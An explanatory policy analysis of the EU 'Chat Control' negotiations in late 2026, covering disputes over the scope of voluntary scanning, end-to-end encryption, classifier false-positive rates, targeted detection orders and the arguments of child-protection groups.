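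The governments disagreed about what providers should be allowed to search for. According to a leaked German diplomatic cable of 18 November, described in the summary's Chinese edition, *歐盟 Chat Control 協商裡的加密與自願掃描範圍* (2026), at least nine countries wanted to let providers search voluntarily for known CSAM, new CSAM and grooming. Several others supported searches for known and new CSAM, and a few would allow only searches for known CSAM. France and Hungary called grooming a red line.

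According to the cable, Parliament wanted searches to target particular users, require prior approval and cover only known material. The Irish government, which chaired the Council's side of the talks, had no mandate to accept Parliament's model of targeted orders for private messages. According to Alexandersson's summary of a Council note on the talks of 29 September, some countries opposed orders against specific users, while others opposed orders that would lead to indiscriminate scanning. Some might accept milder safeguards, such as a search plan and a review afterwards.

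The talks then became more confrontational. On 26 November, Rudl (2026) reported in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* that the Council's side was apparently considering bypassing Parliament's negotiating team. A document leaked on 1 December put the provisional agreement on encryption in doubt, because it contained an Irish proposal to remove the explicit protection for end-to-end encryption from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association warned that this could lead to client-side scanning, according to Reuter (2026) in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*.

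The governments' ambassadors were due to vote on a new negotiating mandate when they met on 2 December, but no official result seems to have been published by 5 December. Reuter considered it far from certain that the negotiators would finish on 8 December. If they don't, the interim rules will still apply until April 2028.

### The scientists' objection

In September 2025, nearly 500 researchers objected to an earlier draft of the CSAR because of the errors it would cause. A new letter had 594 signatories by 1 December 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *Nearly 600 researchers urge EU to reject 'Chat Control' proposal* (2026). They warned that software for detecting CSAM and grooming can't be relied on. A day later the letter had more than 650 signatories, who predicted "millions of false alarms", according to Alvy's *Más de 650 científicos y expertos en seguridad advierten de los peligros*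 (2026).

The number of signatures is not evidence about error rates, but the prediction is easy to check for a service without end-to-end encryption. Microsoft processed about 32 million items a day worldwide in 2023. A classifier with a 1 per cent false positive rate, run on all of them, would have wrongly flagged about 320,000 a day, reaching a million in just over three days. At 0.01 per cent, it would still have wrongly flagged more than a million in the year.

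The prediction is therefore plausible for unknown CSAM and grooming even if the law excludes WhatsApp. It is much less plausible for known CSAM. Even at 1,000 times the false positive rate the Commission quotes for PhotoDNA, Microsoft would get only about 230 false matches a year.

### Limiting scanning to suspects

Parliament's 2023 position allows detection orders only as a last resort, for a limited time and with a judicial authority's approval. The German Bar Association similarly wants judges to issue orders based on concrete suspicion, against identified suspects and only for known material.

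Targeting suspects would also make a classifier's flags far more reliable, because it raises the base rate. Yet the position described in the cable would restrict even targeted searches to known material, which hash matching already detects reliably. This would exclude classifiers from the searches where they would be most reliable.

Parliament also wants to prevent voluntary scanning of everyone's messages, including hash matching, from becoming permanent. The stronger objection to hash matching is that providers should not search people's private messages without any reason to suspect them, however accurate the search is; false positives are a weak argument against it. The interim regulation describes voluntary scanning as an interference with all users' privacy. It justifies its exception partly because the exception is strictly limited and temporary, and a permanent law could not claim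 to be temporary.

### The child-protection groups' case

The Internet Watch Foundation wrote in November 2025 that matching known images is effective, is already in use and protects privacy. Its argument supports keeping hash matching but doesn't apply to classifiers.

The case for classifiers is that a list of known images can't help a child whose abuse has only just begun. If the law allowed only searches for known material, someone else would first have to find the new picture, or the child would have to report the offender. In December 2025, the children's rights network Eurochild quoted a coalition of child-protection groups calling for a permanent legal basis for voluntary detection of every form of online abuse, including grooming. The ECLAG coalition, whose members include the Internet Watch Foundation and ECPAT, an international network against the sexual exploitation of children,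 has long argued for covering known material, new material and grooming.

Governments that want the full scope add that legal uncertainty holds companies back. According to the German cable, the Commission's representative said this was why not all providers searched at scale throughout the EU. Spain's representative mentioned more than 1,000 abuse videos that a Spanish organisation had found on TikTok. That example shows that platforms miss a great deal of abuse, but if the videos were public, as most on TikTok are, it is weak evidence that private messages need to be scanned.

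Supporters also point out that the police often depend on providers to find suspects. Up to 80 per cent of criminal investigations into child sexual abuse begin with providers' reports of images and videos, according to a statement in EUbusiness' *Agreement on EU rules to combat child sexual abuse*. This is a serious problem for Parliament's plan, because a judge can't approve a search of someone whom nobody yet suspects. But the figure doesn't separate private messages from public posts, or classifiers from hash matching and user reports, so it can't show how many investigations would be lost if providers stopped using classifiers on private messages but kept matching known images.
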